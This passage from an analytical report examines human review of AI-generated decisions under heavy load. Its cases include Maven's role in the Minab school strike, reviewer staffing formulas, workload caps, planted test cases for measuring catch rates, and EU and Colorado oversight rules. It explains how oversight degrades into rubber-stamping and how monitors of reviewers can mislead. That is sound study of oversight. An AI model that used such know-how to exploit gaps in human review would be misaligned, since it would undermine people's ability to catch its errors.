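People can therefore stop a mistake when they check the label, select the target or order the strike. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment. The design may well make this possible, since people who do less copying between systems have more time to think, but CSIS offers no error rates to show that it happens in practice.

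Maven also contains a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, whose role is less clear. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Air Force Times says the model ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that is right, it affects the quality of review, because a lawyer who reads only the draft sees the case for approval but not the intelligence behind it.

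"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March, as The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports. He added that AI could turn work that had taken hours or days into seconds. His first statement establishes that the process includes human sign-off. Whether anyone examined the targets before approving them depends on how people used the time that the software saved.

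### How much time there was for each target

With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. Taking 1,000 as the number, the pace was

24 × 60 × 60 / 1,000 = 86 seconds per target.

That sounds like no review at all. But many people can examine different targets at the same time, so the calculation also needs the number of reviewers. The best public figure comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. With 20 people on duty around the clock, the staff time was

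20 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 29 minutes per target.

The pace also slowed after the first day. The Washington Post gives a total of 5,500 targets by 11 March, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 after a month. The last column below assumes that the 20 people worked in two shifts of ten.

| Period | Targets struck | One target every | Staff time each, 20 on duty | Staff time each, 10 on duty |
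|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| First 11 days | 5,500 | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes | 29 minutes |
| First 30 days | 13,000 | 3.3 minutes | 66 minutes | 33 minutes |

None of these times is an estimate of what reviewers did. The 20 people worked in an exercise for a different command. The number who handled Iranian targets is not public but was probably much larger, since the Post reports that the military was bringing in extra analysts to vet targets as conditions changed.

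Other corrections shorten the 29 minutes available for each target. A targeting cell also finds targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage. If checking took a quarter of the cell's time, this would fall to about seven minutes. Reviewers would also have to be busy 100% of the time to average 29 minutes. At a more workable 90%, even people who did nothing but review could average only about 26. The 1,000 strikes also exclude any targets that reviewers rejected. If they had rejected one target for every one they approved, they would have examined 2,000, with half as long for each.

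Software could allow a hundredfold cut in staff without an equal cut in scrutiny. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of the Maven project, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If this was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full-time. A cell of 20 could do a third as much if Maven gathered all its data. A cut of two-thirds is still large, and Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection from somebody who championed the system.

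Much of the review may also have taken place before the war. The United States had compiled Iranian targets for decades. In the usual process, according to the Post, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, typically a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Albergotti adds that human reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 900 of the first day's targets needed only a ten-minute check each, and the other 100 were new and needed two hours each, the work would take 350 hours. Twenty people on duty for 24 hours would have 480 hours in total.

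So the pace alone does not show rubber-stamping. It would be stronger evidence if one commander had personally examined every target that day, because that would have left 86 seconds for each, even without sleep. A commander who approves a prepared list relies on the people who prepared it, so the approval is unreliable if their work was poor or their information was out of date.

### The Minab school strike

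On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, put the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave higher figures. The school had once been part of a naval base, but the Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since 2015. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017.

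The United States has not published an official account of what went wrong. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. The investigating officer, from outside Central Command, reportedly submitted findings in April. In May Cooper told Congress that the school stood on an "active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", according to Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for the findings in July, but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November, according to O'Connor. Everything known about the findings therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

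These people describe a failure that began years before the war. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

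Repeated reviews do little to prevent a mistake like this if every reviewer looks at the same old picture and the same wrong label, because the fifth reviewer is hardly more likely to notice the error than the first. If five reviewers instead each had an independent 50% chance of noticing it, all five would miss it only 3% of the time. Kaine (2026), one of the senators, complained that the school had remained on the list through successive revalidations, each of which would have counted as a completed review.

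In a separate report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites CNN sources who said that in the last weeks before the war, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was badly out of date and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

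In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the failures Bloomberg identified: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, adds staffing cuts to Bloomberg's list.

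Zhang (2026) had already reported, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The team belonged to a wider programme that the Pentagon began in 2022 and ended in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The programme called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them. Such mapping could have brought the school to the attention of someone with the authority to remove it from the target list, though nobody has shown that the old team would have looked at Minab.

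### Whether a careful reviewer would have noticed

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti argued that people, not AI, were to blame. The former officials he interviewed described the compound as a deliberate target, meaning one the military selects in advance from long-standing lists. Analysts had failed to notice changes in the satellite images or to add public information about the school to the database. Without comparing old and new images, a later reviewer would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

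If this is right, Minab is a poor example of the crisis argument. When the evidence on the screen contains no trace of the error, a reviewer is no more likely to catch it in 29 minutes than in 29 seconds. Of the four conditions for a real review, usable evidence would be the one missing, and it would have been missing even with few decisions to review.

The reported warnings weaken this defence. An alert that the intelligence is years old gives a reviewer a reason to look for newer pictures, even if it does not identify the building as a school, and newer pictures showed the walls and the playground. The Decoder describes an optional step in American targeting practice, target vetting, that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether Central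 Command used it.

The check would have taken a fairly small part of the time available. The senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If comparing an old image of a site with a recent one takes an analyst 20 minutes, 20 analysts could have compared 1,000 sites in about 17 hours. Full vetting takes longer, and the first day's targets were only some of the thousands of possible targets in the database. The Post also reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, and that the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts who keep records current. Even so, it seems very likely that someone could have found time to check the targets that had a warning attached.

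The number of warnings could change this judgment. If nearly every Iranian target had an alert that its data was out of date, commanders would have learned very little from the alerts about which targets to worry about, much as a refinery operator learns little from the 200th alarm. The Decoder notes that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so old records are evidently common. A high number of warnings would make the commanders' choice easier to understand but no safer, because much of the list would have needed checking.

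The mistake could have involved both a person and a machine, so the debate over which one made it matters less than it may seem. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that a human had probably made the final decision. That is compatible with Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site. The software could have ranked an old record from the database, and a commander could have approved it, believing that the recommendation reflected current intelligence. This would be automation bias, but without the inquiry's findings it remains a guess. Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight on the role of AI because its sources were involved in examining this strike, while Albergotti's mostly described what normally happens.

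### Changes to the targeting checks

Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which attributes part of its account to Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

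These changes address the missing evidence. An automatic comparison with public maps might well have flagged the school, and a machine can run it on every target, however many there are. But Maven still cannot correct the official database itself. If analysts don't enter the correction, the same error can reappear in the next target list.

Flags also create work for analysts. If Maven flags a fifth of 1,000 targets in a day and each flag takes an analyst an hour to resolve, the flags take up 200 of the 480 hours available from 20 people on duty around the clock. An overloaded team would again have to choose between waiting and ignoring the flags, and commanders had already ignored some at Minab, if CNN's sources are right. It is unclear whether a commander can still override a flag without new evidence. The Pentagon also does not appear to have published a test that shows how many wrong targets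 the new checks catch or how many sound ones they flag.

Cooper had also sent the force a memo on 26 May telling commanders to protect civilian life in "every target nomination" and every strike. *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that a spokesman described it as a general reminder. A reminder may strengthen reviewers' intention to protect civilians, but it doesn't give them newer images or more time.

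So far, only limited evidence supports some targeting experts' hope that better-connected systems and more AI will reduce mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that an analysis of early American use of Maven in Somalia found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. The software has improved a great deal since then, and changes in how the United States fought in Somalia could also have affected the harm.

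### How the premises fare

Both wars support premise 1, that the number of proposals rises in a crisis. In Gaza, by the sources' account, Lavender produced tens of thousands of names, and in Iran the first day's strikes were ten times what had been possible before. But the reviewers' own commanders wanted this rise, unlike the alarm floods that refinery operators face. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The United States also chose the day its war began and drew on a stock of targets it had built up over years. By July, according to Axios's sources, as cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. An organisation with this much control over the rate at which proposals arrive can lower that rate.

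Premise 2, about time, holds only for some targets. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, while a building will still be there next week. But a military that wants surprise has a reason to hit many buildings at once. Bloomberg's sources mention compressed timelines, and Feldstein calls operators' time to review a target "exceedingly small", but neither gives a number. For Minab, the deadline seems to have come largely from the plan of attack. Commanders could have left targets with old intelligence out of the first wave and checked them before striking, though with some loss of military advantage.

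The Iran war supports premise 3 more than one might expect, given that 20 Maven users can apparently replace many people. The military brought in analysts, but people with targeting skills were already scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the roles. The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to think about civilians. Software raised the number of targets a small team could process, while the number of people able to question those targets may have fallen, a change that is harder to see in a count of strikes.

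The reports about Lavender fit premise 4 better than anything else in either war. If they are accurate, officers approved targets after a check that could not detect most errors, and their orders let them skip a fuller one. The cause would then lie at least partly in policy and not only in the habits of overloaded people. At Minab, commanders reportedly approved targets that they could have held back for another look. They were in a hurry, but nobody has shown that they had too many decisions to examine. The USS *Vincennes* case, in which the ship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, is closer to the premise in that respect. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, who had no AI speeding up their work. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, the *Vincennes* crew believed that they were under attack.

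Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether anyone checks a decision afterwards, not whether a human or a machine makes it. At Minab, the military completed two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official replied that the formal investigation had replaced it. Central Command had restricted access to the interviews from that investigation, so commanders still approving strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

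## Staffing, workload limits and proof that review is real

According to Premise 3 of the crisis argument, a surge normally brings a shortage of skilled people, like the one in American targeting. An organisation can try to avoid this by keeping more reviewers available than it usually needs, or it can accept that its review capacity is limited and refuse to overload any reviewer. Either way, it has to check that the reviewers are still catching errors.

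### The square-root rule

As in the Erlang-C formula, let *A* be the workload, which is the number of reviewers who would have to work all the time just to keep up. The square-root staffing rule adds a margin:

*N* = *A* + *β*√*A*.

Here *N* is the number of reviewers, and a manager chooses *β* based on how short the waits should be. The queueing theorists Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt showed in 1981 that if *β* stays fixed as a large team grows, the chance of having to wait stays roughly constant.

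The square root comes from random variation in arrivals. If proposals arrive independently and someone is always free to start on them, the number of reviewers at work fluctuates around *A* with a standard deviation of √*A*. So *β* is the margin measured in standard deviations.

For the team of ten from the earlier calculations, 80 proposals an hour give a workload of 6.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The margin is 3.3 reviewers, *β* is about 1.3, and 17% of proposals have to wait. At 600 an hour the workload is 50 and its square root is 7.1, so the same *β* requires 50 + 9 = 59 reviewers. The Erlang-C formula gives the waits for teams of about this size:

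| Reviewers at 600 an hour | *β* | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 84% | 4.2 minutes |
| 54 | 0.6 | 47% | 36 seconds |
| 57 | 1.0 | 25% | 11 seconds |
| 59 | 1.3 | 15% | 5 seconds |

Adding eight people cuts the wait from four minutes to five seconds, but only if 51 are already at work. For the ordinary team, a jump in workload from 6.7 to 50 is about 17 standard deviations. Chance fluctuations around 80 an hour would never produce a jump that large, and a staffing margin designed for them can't absorb it.

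The rule also assumes that somebody knows the average arrival rate. Suppose a crisis is forecast to bring 600 arrivals an hour, give or take 20%. The workload could be anything from 40 to 60, and at 60 the team of 59 is overloaded. Forecasting errors of this kind grow in proportion to the load, not to its square root, so a crisis plan needs a larger margin than the rule suggests.

If an organisation employed 59 reviewers permanently, they would be busy 11% of the time on an ordinary day. Few organisations would pay for that, so the extra 49 have to come from somewhere else when a surge begins.

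### Surge reserves

Keeping 49 extra reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 147 people, on top of the 30 who fill the ordinary shifts. The extra people could be employees who normally do other work but have trained as reviewers, trained people on call, or staff on loan from another organisation.

Employees from other departments already know how the organisation works and have accounts on its systems, but they need training beforehand and probably a refresher on the day. This takes perhaps an hour for decisions about altered copies of a video, and far longer for decisions about server updates. People on call are already trained and can start within an hour or so if they answer. If only 80% answer, the roster needs 62 people per shift to provide 49 reviewers.

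Mutual aid works well in some fields. American states lend one another emergency workers under a compact that Congress ratified in 1996, and electricity companies send repair crews to one another after storms. Power lines are much the same from state to state, but a borrowed reviewer of AI proposals may not know which server runs the payroll or which customer has a special contract, and may not have permission to see the evidence. Before an emergency, the partners would have to agree on access and confidentiality and train on each other's systems.

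A delay in adding reviewers creates a backlog that takes much longer to clear than the delay itself. If all 49 extra people start work four hours into the surge, they find a backlog of 1,920 proposals. The enlarged team can examine 708 an hour, 108 more than arrive, so it needs almost 18 hours to catch up. If they start after 24 hours, the backlog is 11,520 and clearing it takes more than four days. Training people during the surge makes the backlog grow faster at first. If five of the ten regular reviewers spend the first four hours briefing newcomers, it reaches 2,160 instead of 1,920.

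Reserve reviewers also lose their skill if they never review anything, as operators did in the automated plants Bainbridge described. One remedy is to give each of the 147 reserve reviewers an ordinary review shift once a month. This would take up about a sixth of the team's roughly 900 monthly review shifts, which seems manageable, though the regular reviewers would get less practice.

A deeper problem with mutual aid is that partners may need their reserves on the same day. Suppose that organisations like ours agree to lend two reviewers each. Each lender would have eight people left, and its average wait would rise from 16 seconds to two minutes, which most could tolerate. Supplying the 49 people for one shift would take 25 lenders. If each organisation has a surge on one day in 100, and the surges are independent, nearly all 25 will usually be able to help. But if half of all surges come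 from events that hit everyone, the reserve will be unavailable in half of all surges, probably including the worst crises.

The pandemic caused emergencies at Facebook and YouTube at the same time in March 2020, and administrators everywhere looked for the same expertise in the same week because of PHP2Shell. A commercial supplier of emergency reviewers does not solve this problem if it has promised the same people to several clients. Partners in different industries or timezones, running different software, would be less likely to face emergencies at the same time, but their staff would need more training before they could help.

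### The limit on cervical smears

A workload cap instead protects the time for each review and leaves the organisation to deal with any cases above the limit. American law has for decades capped workloads in laboratories that screen cervical smears, where technologists check slides for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. Most slides are normal, so the work resembles approving a long series of mostly harmless proposals.

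In 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide, rushed them and missed cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year. The regulations that implement the law limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. Both limits work out to 4.8 minutes per slide, almost exactly the pace of our ten reviewers.

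Several details make the cap hard to evade. It applies to each person across all jobs, so a screener can't exceed it by taking a second job. The laboratory has to record how many slides each person examines and how many hours they spend doing so. A supervisor sets each screener's limit, up to the maximum of 100, based on that screener's performance, and reassesses it at least every six months. The laboratory must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cervical slides that a screener judged normal.

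It is hard to say how many more cancers screeners have caught because of the cap, because the same law also brought in the second examinations and required tests of screeners' proficiency. Better evidence comes from machines that pick out the parts of a slide most likely to matter. American regulators count a slide as half if the screener looks only at those parts, which allows up to 200 a day. In 2010 the pathologist Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues reported that screeners using one such system became significantly less accurate when they screened more than 100 slides a day. The study did not test the limit for unaided screening, but it suggests that raising a reviewer's cap because AI summaries shorten each review could make the reviews less accurate.

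Research on patent examiners, which Naito cites, supports the idea behind the cap. When examiners get a promotion that cuts their hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The increase in approvals is also some of the best evidence for premise 4. However, the examiners were working under a permanent quota, not in an emergency.

The cap works partly because smears can usually wait, so a laboratory with too many slides can hold some for a few days or send them elsewhere. In the surge of 600 proposals an hour, a cap of 12 an hour for each of the ten reviewers would allow 120 proper reviews and leave 480 proposals that need some other rule.

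### A cap that slows the agents

When reviewers reach their maximum workload, an organisation can slow or pause the AI agents that generate the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, calls this limit a "reviewer capacity threshold" and recommends a separate one for each level of risk.

The separate levels of risk matter because a plain count treats trivial and dangerous proposals alike. Suppose our ten reviewers can spend 540 of their 600 minutes an hour on reviews, with the rest as slack. High-risk proposals need 15 minutes each and low-risk ones need three. In a quiet hour, 20 high-risk proposals take 300 minutes and leave room for 80 low-risk ones. If a crisis raises the number of high-risk proposals to 32, they take 480 minutes and leave room for only 20 low-risk ones. The reviewers are working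 just as hard, but they review 52 proposals instead of 100. A cap of 100 proposals an hour would have let in far more than they could examine.

The proposal includes no suggested numbers or trial, so an organisation would have to find its own threshold by measuring when reviewers begin to miss things. It also requires the organisation to control the agents. A company can pause its own coding agents, but it cannot stop people from uploading altered copies of a video or pause a change in pressure in a vessel.

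Managers in a hurry may also lift the cap as soon as it starts to constrain them, much as American commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old intelligence. Software could stop showing a reviewer new proposals once he or she reaches the hourly limit. Someone could presumably still override it, but would have to do so openly and leave a record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends giving reviewers the authority to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access to tools or force manual operation. That would let the people who first notice the overload act on it.

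### Linear hiring and compounding output

A more pessimistic objection is that no staffing plan can work for long. Naito argues that hiring and training raise capacity by roughly the same amount each year, while the load from AI-assisted work can grow by a percentage. Let *s* be today's capacity divided by today's load, *a* the capacity added each year as a share of today's, and *g* the yearly growth of the load. The load catches up with capacity after *t* years, where

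(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*).

The left side grows exponentially and the right side linearly, so for any positive *g* the left side eventually exceeds the right. Our ten reviewers have *s* = 1.5 on an ordinary day. At 30% growth, hiring two reviewers a year postpones overload from the year and a half calculated earlier to 3.6 years. If the organisation also halves the growth rate to 15%, overload is more than 11 years away.

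Naito therefore prefers to limit how much work comes in. The proposed scheme, Flow-by-Flow, scores each submission by features a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references, and caps the total score admitted for review. Submissions beyond the cap face a wait tied to the submitter's identity. In simulations, the scheme postpones overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone, but in most of them this advantage disappears if the scheme's effect fades within about six years. The inputs and the linear growth in hiring are assumptions, not measurements of any institution. Naito also works out the case in which review capacity compounds, where the load overtakes capacity only if the load grows faster.

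Naito's argument concerns persistent overload in fields such as patents and peer review, where anybody can submit. It excludes cases such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls its caseload. A short crisis is different because it ends. The organisation needs enough people for a few days, not enough to keep up with exponential growth, and it can borrow them from work that can wait.

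Steady growth in ordinary arrivals makes each crisis harder to staff. If arrivals double from 80 to 160 an hour, which takes 2.6 years at 30% annual growth, a proportional surge brings 1,200 an hour instead of 600. That is enough work to keep 100 reviewers constantly busy. An office would need 113 under the square-root rule, so a plan for 59 covers barely half. It can also be hard to tell a temporary surge from lasting growth. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Borrowing staff for such a month is reasonable only if applications then fall back.

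### Checking that reviewers still catch errors

During a surge, managers need to know within hours whether reviewers are still examining the AI's decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking several measures, including the age of the queue, the time spent on each proposal, how often reviewers override the system, and how many planted errors they detect. The first three are easy to get from logs, but each can mislead.

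The age of the next proposal in line is the most deceptive measure, because reviewers can clear any queue by approving everything unread. Three hours into the surge, that proposal has waited two hours and 24 minutes if the ten reviewers are careful, and no time if they rubber-stamp everything.

Time per proposal is more informative, especially the share of reviews that last only a few seconds, which an average can hide. But a long review time doesn't prove that anybody read the proposal, because the window may just have been left open. Reviewers may also speed up for good reasons, such as having already seen the same harmless command dozens of times.

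The refusal rate is an ambiguous measure of review quality because it also depends on how many proposals are harmful. In the earlier example, 1% of proposals are harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of these if they spend five minutes on each proposal or 37% if they spend one. At five minutes, they refuse 0.9% of proposals. If the crisis triples the harmful share to 3% and reviewers cut their time to one minute, they refuse 1.1%, slightly more than before, even though they miss most of the harmful proposals.

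Planting known-bad cases among the real ones directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts used the same idea.

Planted test cases can reveal a large drop in a team's catch rate within one shift. Suppose a manager plants ten bad proposals in a shift and investigates if reviewers stop six or fewer. A team that really catches 90% would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a team whose catch rate had fallen to 37% would escape notice about 4% of the time. Reviewing the ten cases at five minutes each would take 50 of the team's 4,800 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The manager would need about 70 planted cases to have an 80% chance of noticing a smaller fall, from 90% to 80%, with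 a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Planting test cases can change the performance they are meant to measure. At 120 proposals an hour, a team examines 960 in a shift, of which about ten are harmful, so ten planted cases double the number of harmful ones. If the prevalence effect applies, this should make reviewers more alert. That is welcome, but the result is then weak evidence of how a team without planted cases would perform. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, which can test only for kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Any reviewer would miss the error in a planted target whose label and photograph were equally out of date, but the test would at least show that the fault lay in the evidence.

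*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests drawing some test cases from the organisation's own history. People with ample time first establish the right answer, and reviewers then judge the same case at their normal working pace. Comparing the answers shows how many errors reviewers miss because of the load. It would also help to plant sound proposals, because otherwise a frightened team could score perfectly by refusing everything.

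An organisation should start these measures before a crisis, because a catch rate of 70% during a surge means little without the previous month's rate. It will be tempted to suspend the tests when reviewers are busiest.

### What the European Union requires

Few laws on AI say how much time a reviewer must have. The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

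Neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum time per decision, although "support" arguably includes enough colleagues to share the work. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) says most global companies must now comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained how.

Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This doubles the work, so ten reviewers who each need five minutes per match could confirm only 60 matches an hour.

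The Act allows for emergencies. Police, border and asylum authorities can do without the second person where European or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 46 lets a national authority permit the use of a high-risk system before its formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In the most urgent cases, police or civil protection services may start using the system and apply for permission during or just after its use. But the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including Article 14, so the duty of oversight still applies. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as the targeting software in Gaza and Iran.

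### Colorado's rules on evidence

Colorado comes closer to regulating the reviewer's time. Its law on automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The rules' central provision, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes that an AI system's ranking or score of a person materially influenced a decision if somebody saw it before or while deciding. That presumption brings the system under the law.

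The organisation can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided analysed substantial information besides the AI's output, had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the authority and expertise for it. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who interviews candidates and reads their work samples can probably rebut the presumption despite having seen the scores, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

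A surge in applications could change an employer's legal position even if the employer did nothing differently. A recruiter who might satisfy the test with 20 minutes for each application would fail it with only one. Evidence that the employer has overruled the system also counts in the employer's favour. This is reasonable to consider alongside other evidence, but like any refusal rate it can mislead, because an employer could overrule the system now and then for no good reason.

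Someone who loses out can also ask for a human review afterwards. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Staney writes that the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist. This rules out the obvious shortcut of having AI do the review. McClune recalls a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

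The deadline could encourage haste. If a proper review takes two hours, ten reviewers can complete 40 in a working day and about 1,280 in 45 calendar days. If a crisis brought 3,000 requests in one week, the organisation would have to find more reviewers, miss the deadline or shorten the reviews. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would at least make shortened reviews visible. It requires a record of each reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and written reasons for the outcome, but it does not require anyone to measure a catch rate.

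These duties are not yet secure. Staney notes that the rules have been adopted but are not final, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. He also notes that a court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

California's rules start on the same day but treat human involvement differently. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A reviewer with no time could hardly do that analysis, although time is not a separate condition. A business whose reviewers began rubber-stamping decisions in a crisis might therefore become subject to the rules.

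Colorado's draft has no emergency exception to its standards for human review, but it limits the right to a review to what is "commercially reasonable", and that limit could serve as one. The factors include the organisation's capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers, both of which a crisis reduces. An insurer with thousands of storm claims could argue that it had no reviewers available, but it would have to support this with specific evidence. If the decision had severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing, the insurer would also have to show that a review was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not have changed the result.

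## Triage: choosing which decisions a person examines

In the surge of 600 proposals an hour, ten reviewers who keep to a workload cap can properly examine only 120. If they choose those 120 at random, they see a fifth of the harmful ones. Triage is meant to improve on this by sorting the proposals so that people examine the ones where a review is most likely to prevent harm.

Let *q* be the share of harmful proposals that the sort sends to reviewers. As before, suppose that six proposals an hour are harmful and that a five-minute review catches 90% of those a reviewer sees. The team then stops a share 0.9*q* of the harmful proposals. A random choice makes *q* 20%, so 4.9 harmful actions take effect each hour. A sort that puts 80% of the harmful proposals among the 120 reviewed reduces this to 1.7. In the earlier example, spending one minute on every proposal stopped 37% of the harmful ones,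 so sorting stops more once *q* is above 41%, which even a fairly crude sort could achieve.

### What to sort by

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends sending people the actions that have a high impact, are irreversible, reach outside the organisation, are new to the system, or are made with low confidence. Impact and reversibility affect how much harm a mistake would do, while mistakes are more likely when an action is new or confidence is low. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives an expected loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a database worth $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000, and a one-in-five chance of a $50 mistake has an expected loss of $10. Sorting by uncertainty alone would put the second decision ahead of the first in the review queue, even though its expected loss is a hundred times smaller.

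Novelty needs its own measure because a system can be confident about something unlike anything in its training. Anthropic has scored stakes and reversibility together on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Software can sort decisions by their stakes only if it can recognise those stakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label 100 tools that AI agents can use by what they do, such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. The model matched human labellers on a tool's main action 90% of the time, but only 69% of the time on its full set of actions. Many of the tools were deliberately hard to classify. The model read only each tool's description, so it could not tell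 a harmless use of a tool from a dangerous one.

People may also disagree about what is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asked a language model to play three reviewers with different temperaments and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The reviewers were simulated, but the gap suggests that managers should decide before a crisis how much risk they will tolerate, rather than leave it to whoever is on shift.

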